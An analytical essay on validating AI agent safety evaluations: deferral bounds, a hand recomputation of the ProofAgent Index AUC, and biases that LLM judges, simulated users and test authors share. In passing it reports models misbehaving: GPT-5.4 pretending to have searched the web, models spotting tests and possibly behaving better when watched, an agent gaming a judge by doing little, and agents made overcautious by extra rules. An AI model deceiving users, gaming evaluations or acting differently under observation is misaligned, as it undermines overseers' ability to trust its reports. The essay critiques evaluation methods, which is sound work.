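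GLM-5.2 had the widest gap, 3.7 points, which left little of its margin to cover bad luck, and it was also quite unlucky. Without human review, it was right on 75.7% of the development cases but 73.6% of all 750 cases, so it must have been right on only about 71.5% of the exam cases. Random halves of this size often differ that much. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, with 32% of cases going to a person. That is useful for planning, but it doesn't qualify GLM-5.2, because they worked it out from the exam results and the new margin would have to be tested on new cases.

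The 95% figure also makes the agents look better than they are. The highest target was 85%, and the five-point margin raises it to 90%. That is the most the system can reach when people are right 90% of the time and the agents do worse. At that target, every configuration sent more than 90% of cases to a person. The margin makes a frozen policy much more likely to qualify, but at high targets it does so by leaving the agents very few cases to decide.

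### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The 90% success rate for human review is the weakest part of the study. CliniCARE-Bench offers some evidence about it. Three AI models produced the benchmark's reference answers by majority vote, and clinicians checked a sample of them. The clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 answers they checked (91%), including all 46 on which the models were unanimous but only 18 of the 24 (75%) on which the models split two to one. READY sends people the cases an agent is least confident about, and these are probably more like the 24 split answers than the 46 unanimous ones. When two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases, they agreed on 80% of them.

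If reviewers succeeded 75% of the time, only five of the 16 frozen policies would still qualify at the 76% target: those for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.6-Flash. The policy for GPT-5.6-Luna would fail even if reviewers succeeded 88% of the time. Twenty-four cases are too few to establish the 75% figure, and the clinicians had reports from three models, which a reviewer in service might not have. Still, a hospital should measure how often its reviewers succeed on the cases an agent sends them before relying on any of these results.

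A team must also fix the success rate it assumes before the exam, because choosing the rate afterwards could let it choose whether the agent passes. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other assumed rates, GPT-5.6-Luna qualified at 80% and 90% but not at 85%. A higher assumed rate allows a lower threshold, so the agent keeps more cases and its own errors count for more.

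The target also has to be fixed before the exam, because each bound holds only for one target and one policy named in advance. GLM-5.2 failed at targets of 71% and 76% but qualified at 80%, where it sent 37.6% of cases to a person. Each test has up to a 5% chance of qualifying a policy that misses its target, so the chance of at least one such mistake across three tests can be as high as 15%.

Comparing many agents raises the same problem. A hospital that has already chosen GPT-5.6-Luna can use that agent's bound unchanged. But if it tests all 16 agents and picks the qualifying one that needs the least review, it needs bounds that hold for all 16 together. The simplest method is to divide the 5% risk by 16 and compute each bound with 99.7% confidence. The bound for GPT-5.6-Luna then falls to about 74% and the one for MiniMax-M3 to about 75%, so neither qualifies at 76%. The other 13 still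 do.

The bound itself does not quite follow the paper's own method. The method section says that the share of cases sent to a person varies from sample to sample, and that the bound should therefore not treat the observed share as fixed. Appendix B.1, which gives the calculation behind the published figures, does treat it as fixed. It computes a lower bound on the agent's success rate for the cases it kept, then combines this with the assumed 90% using the shares observed in the exam. The variance of a single case's contribution to R is

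ca(1 − a) + c(1 − c)(h − a)²,

and the appendix leaves out the second term.

The missing term is small here because the agents' success rates on the cases they kept were not far from 90%. For GPT-5.6-Luna, which qualified by the narrowest margin, c is 0.584 and a is 0.721, so the two terms are 0.117 and 0.008. Including the second term lowers the bound from 76.4% to 76.3%, and no verdict at the 76% target changes.

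The choice of formula can matter more than this omission. Under the method section, the team can use any valid bound for results between 0 and 1, provided it names the bound in advance. One such bound, Hoeffding's inequality, makes no assumption about how the results are distributed. With 375 independent cases, it lies 6.3 points below the estimate, and GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would both have failed at 76% under it.

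## The ProofAgent Index study recomputed from its published table

A twelve-row table in the ProofAgent Index study, the July 2026 source of several earlier examples, contains all the data behind its main result. Anyone can recompute that result by hand, whereas checking READY's bounds takes hundreds of cases. The reported AUC of 0.98 is about right, but the table does not support the claim that the full index predicts failure better than its parts.

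### The index and the study

The *ProofAgent Index* combines four scores, each out of 100. The behavior score, E, comes from adversarial test conversations. The context score, Q, grades the instructions, tool descriptions and reference documents that the agent works with. The compliance score, C, covers the laws and controls that apply to the agent, and the governance score, G, covers the organization's ability to authorize, monitor and audit it. With the default equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

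index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4).

The index is a geometric mean, so one very low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. An agent with scores of 2, 28, 55 and 50 has an average of 33.75 but an index of 19.81. An agent needs an index of 85 to count as ready and 65 to be released with caveats. A hard block caps the index at 64, which rules out both.

The paper declares that Bousetouane works for ProofAI, which develops the index and the testing software. ProofAI also holds the copyright to the software, and the software's package page lists Bousetouane as the original author. These ties are a reason to check the numbers, and Bousetouane deserves credit for publishing enough of them to allow it.

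The study tested twelve agent configurations, combining three models with two operating contexts in each of two domains, healthcare and finance. The weak model was Llama 3 8B, the middle one Llama 3.3 70B and the strong one Llama 4 Maverick. The baseline context had vague instructions, poorly described tools, few guardrails and no complete governance profile. The full context improved on all of these.

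Each configuration had 25 development turns and ten exam turns, with different traps. It failed if the exam contained a release-blocking failure or more failures than its risk level allowed. These are the results:

| Domain | Model | Context | E | Q | C | G | Index | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Weak | Baseline | 2 | 28 | 55 | 50 | 19.81 | FAIL |
| Healthcare | Weak | Baseline | 3 | 30 | 56 | 51 | 22.52 | FAIL |
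| Finance | Middle | Baseline | 50 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 52.98 | FAIL |
| Healthcare | Middle | Baseline | 51 | 40 | 69 | 62 | 54.35 | FAIL |
| Finance | Strong | Baseline | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | FAIL |
| Healthcare | Strong | Baseline | 52 | 44 | 71 | 64 | 56.78 | FAIL |
| Finance | Weak | Full | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | FAIL |
| Healthcare | Weak | Full | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | FAIL |
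| Finance | Middle | Full | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | PASS |
| Healthcare | Middle | Full | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | PASS |
| Finance | Strong | Full | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | PASS |
| Healthcare | Strong | Full | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | PASS |

The six configurations with the baseline context are also the six that received a hard block.

### Counting the 32 pairs

Eight configurations failed and four passed, which gives 32 pairs of one failed and one passing configuration. Six of the failed configurations used the baseline context and have an index below 57, while every passing configuration has at least 80, so these six give 24 correct pairs. The weak finance agent with the full context, at 69.95, adds four more. The weak healthcare agent with the full context, at 80.00, is below three of the passing agents and tied with the fourth, which brings the total to 31 correct pairs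 and one tie. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 31.5/32 = 0.984, which rounds to the reported 0.98.

The tie exists only because of rounding. Before rounding, the failing healthcare agent has an index of 80.002 and the passing finance agent has 79.997. The failing agent scores higher, so the pair counts as zero and the AUC drops to 31/32 = 0.969.

A difference of 0.005 points is too small to show which agent is better. It depends on the healthcare agent's behavior score of 52.04, the only one of the 48 component scores in the table that is not a whole number. If that score were 52, the agent's index would be 79.986, the pair would be in the right order and the AUC would be 1. With so few configurations, the order of a single pair changes the AUC by 0.03.

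### The parts compared with the whole

Bousetouane also compared the index with simpler predictors of the same outcomes. Recomputing them from the table gives different results:

| Predictor | Correct pairs out of 32 | Recomputed AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior score alone | 32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Context score alone | 27 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Geometric mean of behavior and context | 32 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
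| Ordinary average of all four scores | 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Index without the cap | 31 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Index with the cap | 31 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The largest discrepancy is in the first row. The failing agents' behavior scores are all 52.04 or lower, and the passing agents' are all 96 or higher, so the behavior score separates the two groups perfectly. With eight failures and four passes, an AUC of 0.80 would mean that 25.5 of the 32 pairs were ranked correctly. That is possible for groups of this size, but not with these scores, so the published comparison may come from a different version of the data.

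The cap can't have raised the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, because the paper's raw and final values are identical in every row. All six blocked configurations already had an index below 57, under the cap of 64. The two reported figures match the AUC computed without rounding (0.969) and with rounding (0.984), so rounding may explain the apparent improvement.

Bousetouane concludes that behavior alone does not fully explain the exam results and that context, compliance, governance and the hard block each improve the prediction. In the published table, adding the other scores makes the separation worse. The two configurations that end up level at 80.00 show how:

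| Scores in the geometric mean | Weak healthcare agent, full context (FAIL) | Middle finance agent, full context (PASS) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 52.0 | 96.0 |
| E and Q | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| E, Q and C | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| E, Q, C and G | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The healthcare agent has the best context, compliance and governance scores in the study. They raise its overall score to the level of an agent that passed, despite its poor behavior score. A geometric mean limits this compensation but does not prevent it.

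The study gives no evidence that the full index predicts best. It also doesn't prove that the behavior score is the better predictor in general, since the two differ by one pair. There may still be good reasons to look at governance. A bank might refuse to release an agent whose actions nobody can audit, however well it behaves in a ten-turn exam. But the bank can check this separately, and averaging it with behavior makes both harder to see. Bousetouane partly agrees, and argues that reports should always show the four scores next to the index.

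### A rule that needs no testing

Every outcome in the table also follows from a rule that uses no test results at all: an agent passes if it has the full context and does not use the weakest model. The labels on their own give these AUCs:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Which model the agent uses | 0.75 |
| Which context it has | 0.875 |
| Both, combined in the rule | 1.00 |

The context label alone ("baseline" or "full") predicts the exam result slightly better than the detailed context score, which has an AUC of 0.84.

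The rule has the advantage of hindsight, since it was easy to write after seeing the outcomes. But a much larger run of the same twelve configurations explains why it works. That run had 10,000 turns in 1,000 sessions, and Bousetouane reports the share of turns with a defect:

| Model | Baseline context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Middle | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% |

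These rates come from traps, so they are much higher than a company should expect in service. The gap between the rates is what matters for the validation. Every group of agents has a defect either in about half of its turns or more, or in fewer than 1% of them. Suppose an agent fails an exam if it makes more than two errors in ten independent turns. An agent with a defect rate of 49% would fail about 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.84% would fail less than once in 10,000 exams. Almost any reasonable exam would sort these agents correctly, and so would almost any score that drops when either the model or the context is poor.

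The twelve configurations amount to about four different situations, one of which passes. The middle and strong models have nearly the same defect rates, and so do the two domains, at 41.64% for finance and 41.94% for healthcare.

The same problem arises when researchers predict failures during an agent's run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's success rate, and nothing from the individual run, has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, because every attempt at the task gets the same prediction.

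In one of the larger data sets, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall but only 0.50 within tasks. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the overall figures were from different tasks or different models. Such a predictor can help a team decide which tasks should get more computing time, but not which run to stop.

The same effect can make a predictor look accurate even when it has no information about what it is supposed to measure. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a method that assigned the same difficulty to every task had an AUC of 0.715 for predicting success, because the agents differed in ability. Using difficulties estimated from the actual results raised the AUC only to 0.937.

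*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison:

AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups,

where λ is the share of pairs whose members belong to the same group. In the ProofAgent study, suppose the groups are the two contexts. All four passing agents have the full context, as do two of the eight failing ones, so eight of the 32 pairs share a context and λ is 0.25. The index gets every pair between contexts right and seven of the eight within a context:

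0.25 × 0.875 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.969.

The context score also ranks every pair from different contexts correctly, but only three of the eight pairs from the same context. Its AUC of 0.84 comes entirely from separating the full context from the baseline.

If agents are grouped by model and context, λ is zero. The healthcare and finance versions of each combination had the same outcome, so no failing agent can be compared with a passing one that has the same model and kind of context. But this is the comparison a team usually needs late in development, when it has chosen a model, written careful instructions and wants to know whether the latest draft is good enough.

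A study can expose this problem by reporting simple baselines next to its score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for several safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' behavior are safe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, even though they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

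Wang and colleagues also tested whether three safety scores predicted success on customer-service tasks better than two general-knowledge tests did. The knowledge tests correlated with success at 0.60, and no safety score detectably improved the prediction. However, with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only an added correlation of about 0.62 or more, so smaller contributions remain possible. The ProofAgent Index needs a similar comparison with the behavior score and with the model and context labels.

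### Scores fixed by the experiment

Separate traps test the behavior score fairly because that score depends on what the agent did in particular turns. The context and governance scores depend largely on the agent's documents, which are the same in development and in the exam and would have been the same with any other 25 development turns.

This problem differs from shared noise because a grade for a set of instructions contains no luck from the exam turns. Predicting behavior from instructions is also legitimate. But Bousetouane deliberately made one set of documents weak and the other strong, so a low context score for the weak set mostly confirms that the grader detected the weakness. Testing whether the score predicts failure in general requires many sets of documents that nobody designed to be at opposite extremes.

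*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026), a companion paper, describes the context score as a grade for the agent's setup rather than for its conduct in a run. If the score depended only on the setup, it should be the same whichever model reads the documents. But in the table, the three finance agents with the full context have context scores of 78, 72 and 87. Either their documents differed, the judges were inconsistent, or something from the test conversations affected the grades.

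Other parts of the table are surprisingly regular. With the baseline context, all three models score exactly one point higher in healthcare than in finance on behavior, two on context, one on compliance and one on governance. Model judges are usually less consistent. In the package documentation, Bousetouane tells users to expect final scores to vary by about half a point out of ten, or five points out of 100, when an Anthropic model runs the tests.

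The behavior scores are also very close to the results of the 10,000-turn run. Six configurations belong to groups that passed between 48% and 51% of turns in that run, and their behavior scores lie between 48 and 52. A pass rate measured on 25 independent turns would typically miss the true rate by ten points. The scores may be this close because Bousetouane's harness averages several graded metrics, which could make them steadier than a pass rate, or because Bousetouane averaged more runs than the paper describes. The transcripts and the judges' original grades would show whether either explanation is right.

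The software could also have made behavior scores depend on the context. In the May 2026 release, Bousetouane's harness capped an agent's scores at 5 out of 10 for following instructions and 8 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination if the team supplied no context files. The agents in the study did have files, though poor ones in the baseline condition, and the paper does not mention such caps. Even if the caps applied, an agent with full marks on the other three metrics could have reached 86 out of 100. The middle and strong agents with the baseline context scored only 50 to 52, so something else must have caused most of their shortfall.

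### What the separate exam achieved

The behavior score ranked all eight agents that failed the held-out traps below all four that passed, though it was computed without those traps. If the twelve configurations are independent, an uninformative score would produce this ranking by chance one time in 495. If the two domains are really copies of each other, the chance is one in 15. Either way, this is some evidence that large differences in behavior carry over to new traps.

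With differences this large, reusing the exam turns would probably have given a similar AUC, but nobody could then have ruled out shared noise as its cause. Bousetouane also computed the AUC over configurations rather than turns, and warned that twelve configurations are too few to claim much robustness.

Another agent failed the exam although the index did not clearly flag it. This healthcare agent, with the weak model and the full context, had excellent documents and an index of 80, enough for release with caveats. Bousetouane takes its failure as a sign that good context and governance can't fully make up for a weak model. The table supports that reading. It also supports the paper's broader point that a strong model is not enough by itself, because the strong model failed in both domains with the baseline context.

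### A grid with harder comparisons

A medical test can look better or worse depending on which patients a study includes, a related problem that doctors call *spectrum bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. In a review of published studies, its measured accuracy was 14 times higher in patients with symptoms of a rupture than in those without. That estimate may be right for patients with symptoms, but it is a poor guide to screening everyone else. The ProofAgent result is similarly limited to telling terrible agents from very good ones.

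A harder study would leave out the baseline context and compare agents that a company might plausibly release. Some useful pairs, each with the same model, would be:

| First agent | Second agent | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Full context by another writer | Whether the score can rank agents that have the same labels |
| Full context | Same context without advice on when to use each tool | Whether it detects one missing part |
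| Full context | Same context with many more guardrails | Whether it can tell useful rules from excessive ones |
| Full context | Same context with a thin governance profile | Whether governance predicts behavior at all |

The third pair matters because better documents do not always produce better behavior. In the companion paper, Bousetouane tested agents with poor, structured and "hardened" contexts. The hardened contexts added guardrails, rules for escalating cases and requests for confirmation. From poor to structured, the context score rose from 4.37 to 8.08 out of 10 and the behavior score rose from 3.15 to 5.49. From structured to hardened, the context score rose to 8.68, but the behavior score fell to 5.16 and critical failures increased from 1.33 to 1.56 per evaluation.

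Bousetouane suggests that the extra rules made the agents too cautious. The decline is small and may be partly noise. Still, the paper's positive correlations between context and behavior (0.40 to 0.63) pool all three levels, so they may come largely from the jump from poor to structured context. A study with only the two extremes would have missed the decline.

In the fourth pair, the agent should behave the same either way, provided it can't read the governance profile and the exam's pass rule doesn't change. But if the middle finance agent's governance score fell from 79 to 50, its index would fall from 80 to 71. That drop may be right for a measure of how well a company controls its agent, but it wouldn't help predict the exam result.

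Five contexts, four models and two domains would make 40 configurations. Bousetouane used 10,000 turns on twelve configurations, and the same number would give each of the 40 about 125 development turns and 125 exam turns. The exam has to be longer because the agents would be more alike. If one agent makes errors on 5% of turns and another on 15%, and errors are independent across turns, then on a ten-turn exam that allows two errors, the first agent fails 1% of the time and the second only 18%. On a 125-turn exam that allows 12 errors, the first still fails 1% of the time, but the second fails 95% of the time. If errors were correlated across turns, the longer exam would distinguish the agents somewhat less reliably.

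Such a study would be a fair test of the index. About one time in six, the agent that fails 15% of turns makes no more errors on only 25 development turns than the agent that fails 5%. A careful reading of the documents might reveal a weakness that did not show up in those turns, in which case the context score would improve the prediction. To find out, the team should decide in advance to compare the index with the behavior score alone, and to report the AUC separately for pairs of agents that share a model and a kind of context.

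## Errors that separate turns still share

Checking the score on separate turns keeps the same chance errors from affecting both the score and the check. It does not remove an error that recurs in every turn, such as a judge's habit of excusing failures when an agent sounds polite.

Suppose again that all agents are equally good and fail 20% of turns. Each agent writes in its own style, and the judge is lenient toward some styles and harsh toward others. Even over an unlimited number of turns, the failure rates that the judge records would then vary between agents, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 percentage points. A team computes each score from 25 turns and each outcome from ten others. The judge treats an agent's style the same way in both sets, which contributes 0.10² = 0.010 to the covariance. Noise adds 0.006 to the variance of the score and 0.015 to the variance of the outcome,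 so

correlation = 0.010 / √[(0.010 + 0.006)(0.010 + 0.015)] = 0.50.

In the earlier example, real differences of the same size between agents produced this same correlation, so you can't tell from the numbers alone whether the score reflects bad agents or only the judge's taste. When two measurements agree because the same method, with the same faults, produced both, this is called *shared-method bias*.

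Collecting more turns makes the problem worse. With 250 turns in each set, the noise almost disappears and the correlation rises to 0.94, even though the agents are still equally good.

Real agents differ in quality as well as style. Suppose their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's leniency, which is unrelated to quality, adds variation with a standard deviation of another 10. With the same noise, the score and the exam correlate at 0.66. If unbiased reviewers graded the exam instead, the biased judge's score would correlate with their results at only 0.39, while an unbiased judge's score would correlate at 0.50. The shared bias therefore makes the score less accurate while raising the correlation used to validate it.

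### The judge

Judges respond to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) showed models pairs of identical answers, one with an apology added at the start. Most of the models rated the apologetic version as safer, up to 98% of the time, while one model, Command R, leaned the other way. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a separate model rewrote answers as bullet points, news or stories without changing their meaning. The story style made judges more likely to accept unsafe answers, and bullet points slightly improved their accuracy. Neither change had much effect on human judgments. One line in an agent's instructions can make it apologize first or answer in bullet points, so these habits differ between configurations and stay the same from turn to turn.

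An agent that does very little can also look good in both sets. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to handle sensitive records but looked only at their metadata. The judge counted this as safe handling, but a human reviewer marked the test as not applicable because the agent had never reached the point where it could leak anything.

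Bousetouane compared large and small harness models on eight agents. The customer-support agent's score rose from 6.60 to 9.00 when a small model ran the harness, but the other seven agents' scores differed by at most 0.4 points out of 10.

The harness model also plans and writes the attacks, so the small model might have written easier ones. But a published example suggests that the difference comes from the judging, because both models graded the same transcript. The tester had asked for a short scene about a support representative who gives in to pressure. The agent wrote one in which the representative confirms that a renewal will be charged to the customer's Amex card. The small model treated the scene as a harmless teaching example and found no failures. The large model found four minor ones because it counted a disclosure inside a story as a disclosure. The large model's verdict seems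 more prudent, but whether the agent revealed anything depends partly on whether the real account had an Amex, which only the account record could show.

If a team used the small model throughout, an agent that readily puts account details into stories would get a high score and then pass its exam. The two models agree closely on the other seven scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could agree because they miss the same failures.

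The index study used a small local model as its main judge and a larger model as a fallback. Bousetouane writes that the fallback rate should be reported, since a fallback changes which model grades a turn, but the paper does not give the rate. It matters most if it differs between agents. In the earlier harness experiments, a second model took over when a provider's filter blocked the grading of security-related material. The second model would grade agents that produce more of that material more often, on both development and exam turns. A local judge has no provider filter, so the fallbacks in the index study may have had other causes.

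### The traps and the simulated user

Traps written by one author can also share that author's habits. For example, the electricity company's author might always have the attacker claim authority, as a relative, a lawyer or an official from the regulator. An agent with a strict rule about authority would do well on all these traps, including new ones. But it might still refund anyone who lies about a payment, which a second author might have thought to test.

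Tests written by different authors often give conflicting results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory rankings, and Wang and colleagues cite a study of 12 models that found low agreement across four benchmarks. Authorship explains only part of this, because the benchmarks also measure different things. One tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in stored records, and another tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. To isolate the author's influence, a team could have two people write traps from the same description of each trap family and compare how agents do on each person's traps.

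Both sets usually share a simulated user as well. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, a part normally played by a model. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be more polite and to volunteer more details. For instance, only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

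In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study also found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that writes only standard English would hide this gap in both the turns used to compute the score and the turns used to check it.

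A simulator that helped every agent equally would inflate pass rates without changing the order of the agents. This would mislead a team qualifying one agent but do less harm to the validation of a score. But equal help seems unlikely, because a simulated customer who gives the account number unasked gives the most help to an agent that would have forgotten to ask for it. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each based their main results on a single agent, so they do not show how much the order of many agents would change.

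Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. On tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Some of this gap is probably because some tasks were selected through bad luck. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row, and would on average look easier in any new set of runs.

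The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of runs from tests like those in OpenAI's system cards (its safety reports on new models). If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, it will probably do so in both sets of turns.

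### A blocking rule on both sides

Psychologists call it *criterion contamination* when something irrelevant affects the outcome measure, especially something that also influences the predictor. A hard block can cause this if the same rule lowers the score and fails the agent in the exam.

Suppose the electricity company blocks any agent that claims an action without a matching entry in the tool log. All twelve versions of its agent are equally good, each failing 20% of turns. But three of them use newer software that records the refund tool under a different name, so the rule blocks them even when they behave correctly. Those three get a score of zero in development and a FAIL in the exam. The other nine each have a 32% chance of failing a ten-turn exam that allows two errors, and their scores don't predict which of them will fail. The expected AUC is about 0.77, entirely because the tool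 names don't match.

The hard blocks in the index study did not change any published score, so they can't explain its high AUC. But Bousetouane lists blocking conditions that have little to do with an agent's conduct, such as missing compliance evidence or an unresolved governance finding, and does not say which of them could fail an agent in the exam. If missing documents both lowered an agent's governance score and caused it to fail the exam, the score and the exam result would agree regardless of how the agent behaved.

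The company should keep the rule in the exam, because false refund claims are among the failures it wants to predict. It can have someone check every block by hand before recording the outcome. It can also plan a second analysis in which blocks count toward the score but only confirmed harm, such as a wrong payment, counts as a FAIL.

### Choosing what to predict

Even with a perfect judge, the score may predict the wrong thing. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 problems. Each problem starts with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is on, then adds two follow-up questions. A judge graded each dialogue on five qualities, including consistency and efficiency, and separately decided whether the agent had fully resolved each request.

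The two measures ranked the models very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.23:

| Model | Dialogue quality | Rank | Requests resolved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

Both measures came from the same dialogues and the same judging model, so different turns or judges can't explain the disagreement. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any agent, and the quality rubric rewards economy. On one problem, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but resolved none of the three requests.

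The correlation of 0.23 depends heavily on GPT-5.4-mini. Among the other eight models, it is 0.64. A score based on the rubric might therefore work reasonably well for most agents and still lead someone to choose one that often leaves customers without an answer.

For a company that wants problems solved, resolved requests are a better outcome to measure than quality grades. The judge also agreed with people more closely on whether requests were resolved (0.68, versus 0.53 for quality grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the judge is given only the tool results for the current request, so it can penalize an agent for correctly reusing information looked up earlier. The judging model was also one of the nine agents, though it finished last on requests resolved, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself.

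### More independent outcomes

A team can make its exam more independent of the score in several ways:

| Outcome | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New turns from the same harness | Model calls | The judge, trap author, simulated user and blocking rules are the same |
| Traps by another author | Several days of an expert's time | The judge and simulated user are the same |
| A second judge | More model calls | Models tend to make the same mistakes |
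| Human labels | Hours of reading for each study | People disagree, and style can sway them too |
| Checks of the system's actual state | A database to reset and a correct result for every trap | The checks miss harmful or misleading words |
| Incidents in use | Monitoring, waiting and possible harm to customers | Many failures go unnoticed, and the company sees only agents it released |

The order is approximate, and taking one step doesn't accomplish the others. Checking the database removes the judge's taste from the outcome, but the same author may still have written the traps. Using both database checks and a second author removes two shared sources of error.

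**A second judge.** If the second judge's leniency correlates at 0.5 with the first's, the spurious correlation in the opening example falls from 0.50 to 0.25. It disappears only if the two judges' tastes are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average. Using the formula for turns in a session, nine such judges are worth

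9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine disagreed with the human majority, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Judging a long transcript is a different task, so the exact number may not carry over. The three judges in ProofAgent Harness are normally one model with three sets of instructions, and they probably share even more errors.

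A high overall rate of agreement with human labels doesn't rule out a judge that is too lenient with some agents and too harsh with others. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety labels on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%) and disagreed on the other 10.3%. If the errors for each agent all go in one direction, only about 8% of verdicts need to be wrong to produce a 10-point standard deviation in leniency across agents. The team therefore has to compare the judge with people separately for each agent, or at least for each style of writing.

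Human labels are also imperfect. Pairs of reviewers in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) agreed on 128 of 160 four-turn conversations (80%), and individual reviewers agreed with the model judge about as often (78%). When both reviewers gave the same label, the judge matched it 85% of the time. This disagreement is less dangerous than shared bias, because random errors in the human labels lower the correlation with the score instead of raising it. The readers should not see the judge's verdicts or the agents' names. One reader needs about eight hours to label 20 exam turns for each of twelve agents, at two minutes a turn.

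A program that checks the agent's actions against fixed rules isn't affected by how politely the agent writes. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), such checks of tool calls found 27 safety violations. A model judge missed 12 of them, although it had the full transcript and the source code of the checks. With the complete logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

Fixed checks can also be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a particular sequence of tool calls caught all 50 planted cases of an agent using the wrong tool, but it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's own checker had passed. An agent can often reach the right result with a different sequence, so it is usually better to check the final state than the exact steps.

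The final database state doesn't show what the customer experienced. Zhou and colleagues compared tau-bench's database check with the opinions of participants, who thought 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful and 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements reflect faults in the check, which may reject a valid solution, and others arise because customers can't see the database. The customer who received the invented complaint number, for example, would have left satisfied. The company needs both a check of the complaints table to catch that failure and a person reading the transcript to catch rude or confusing explanations.

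### Predicting behavior in service

Most evidence about tests comes from other tests, but Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehavior with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model.

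When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of banned content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, the replayed conversations were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The difficult prompts resemble traps, because they were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Traps remain useful for finding failures, but this result suggests they are a poor way to estimate whether failures will become more or less common in service. The comparison covers only chat models from one company, not agents that issue refunds.

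Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is probably largely because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others, just as differences between groups raised the AUC in the ProofAgent study. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as predictions worked about as well overall. The replay method did better mainly when rates changed substantially. It also underestimated one behavior by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and it did so 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

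Even this comparison has shared-method bias, because the same grader scored the turns before and after release. If the grader overlooks a kind of deception, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be too low, and they will agree.

The electricity company could replay its own past chats in the same way. Real customers wrote the messages, so there is no trap author, and no simulated user until the conversation has to continue. The tools' responses would have to be simulated, though, because the new agent must not issue real refunds during a test. Williams and colleagues used one model to imitate tool responses for coding agents and another to tell real continuations from simulated ones. The second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code and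 records of past tool responses. A company would need similar records for its billing system.

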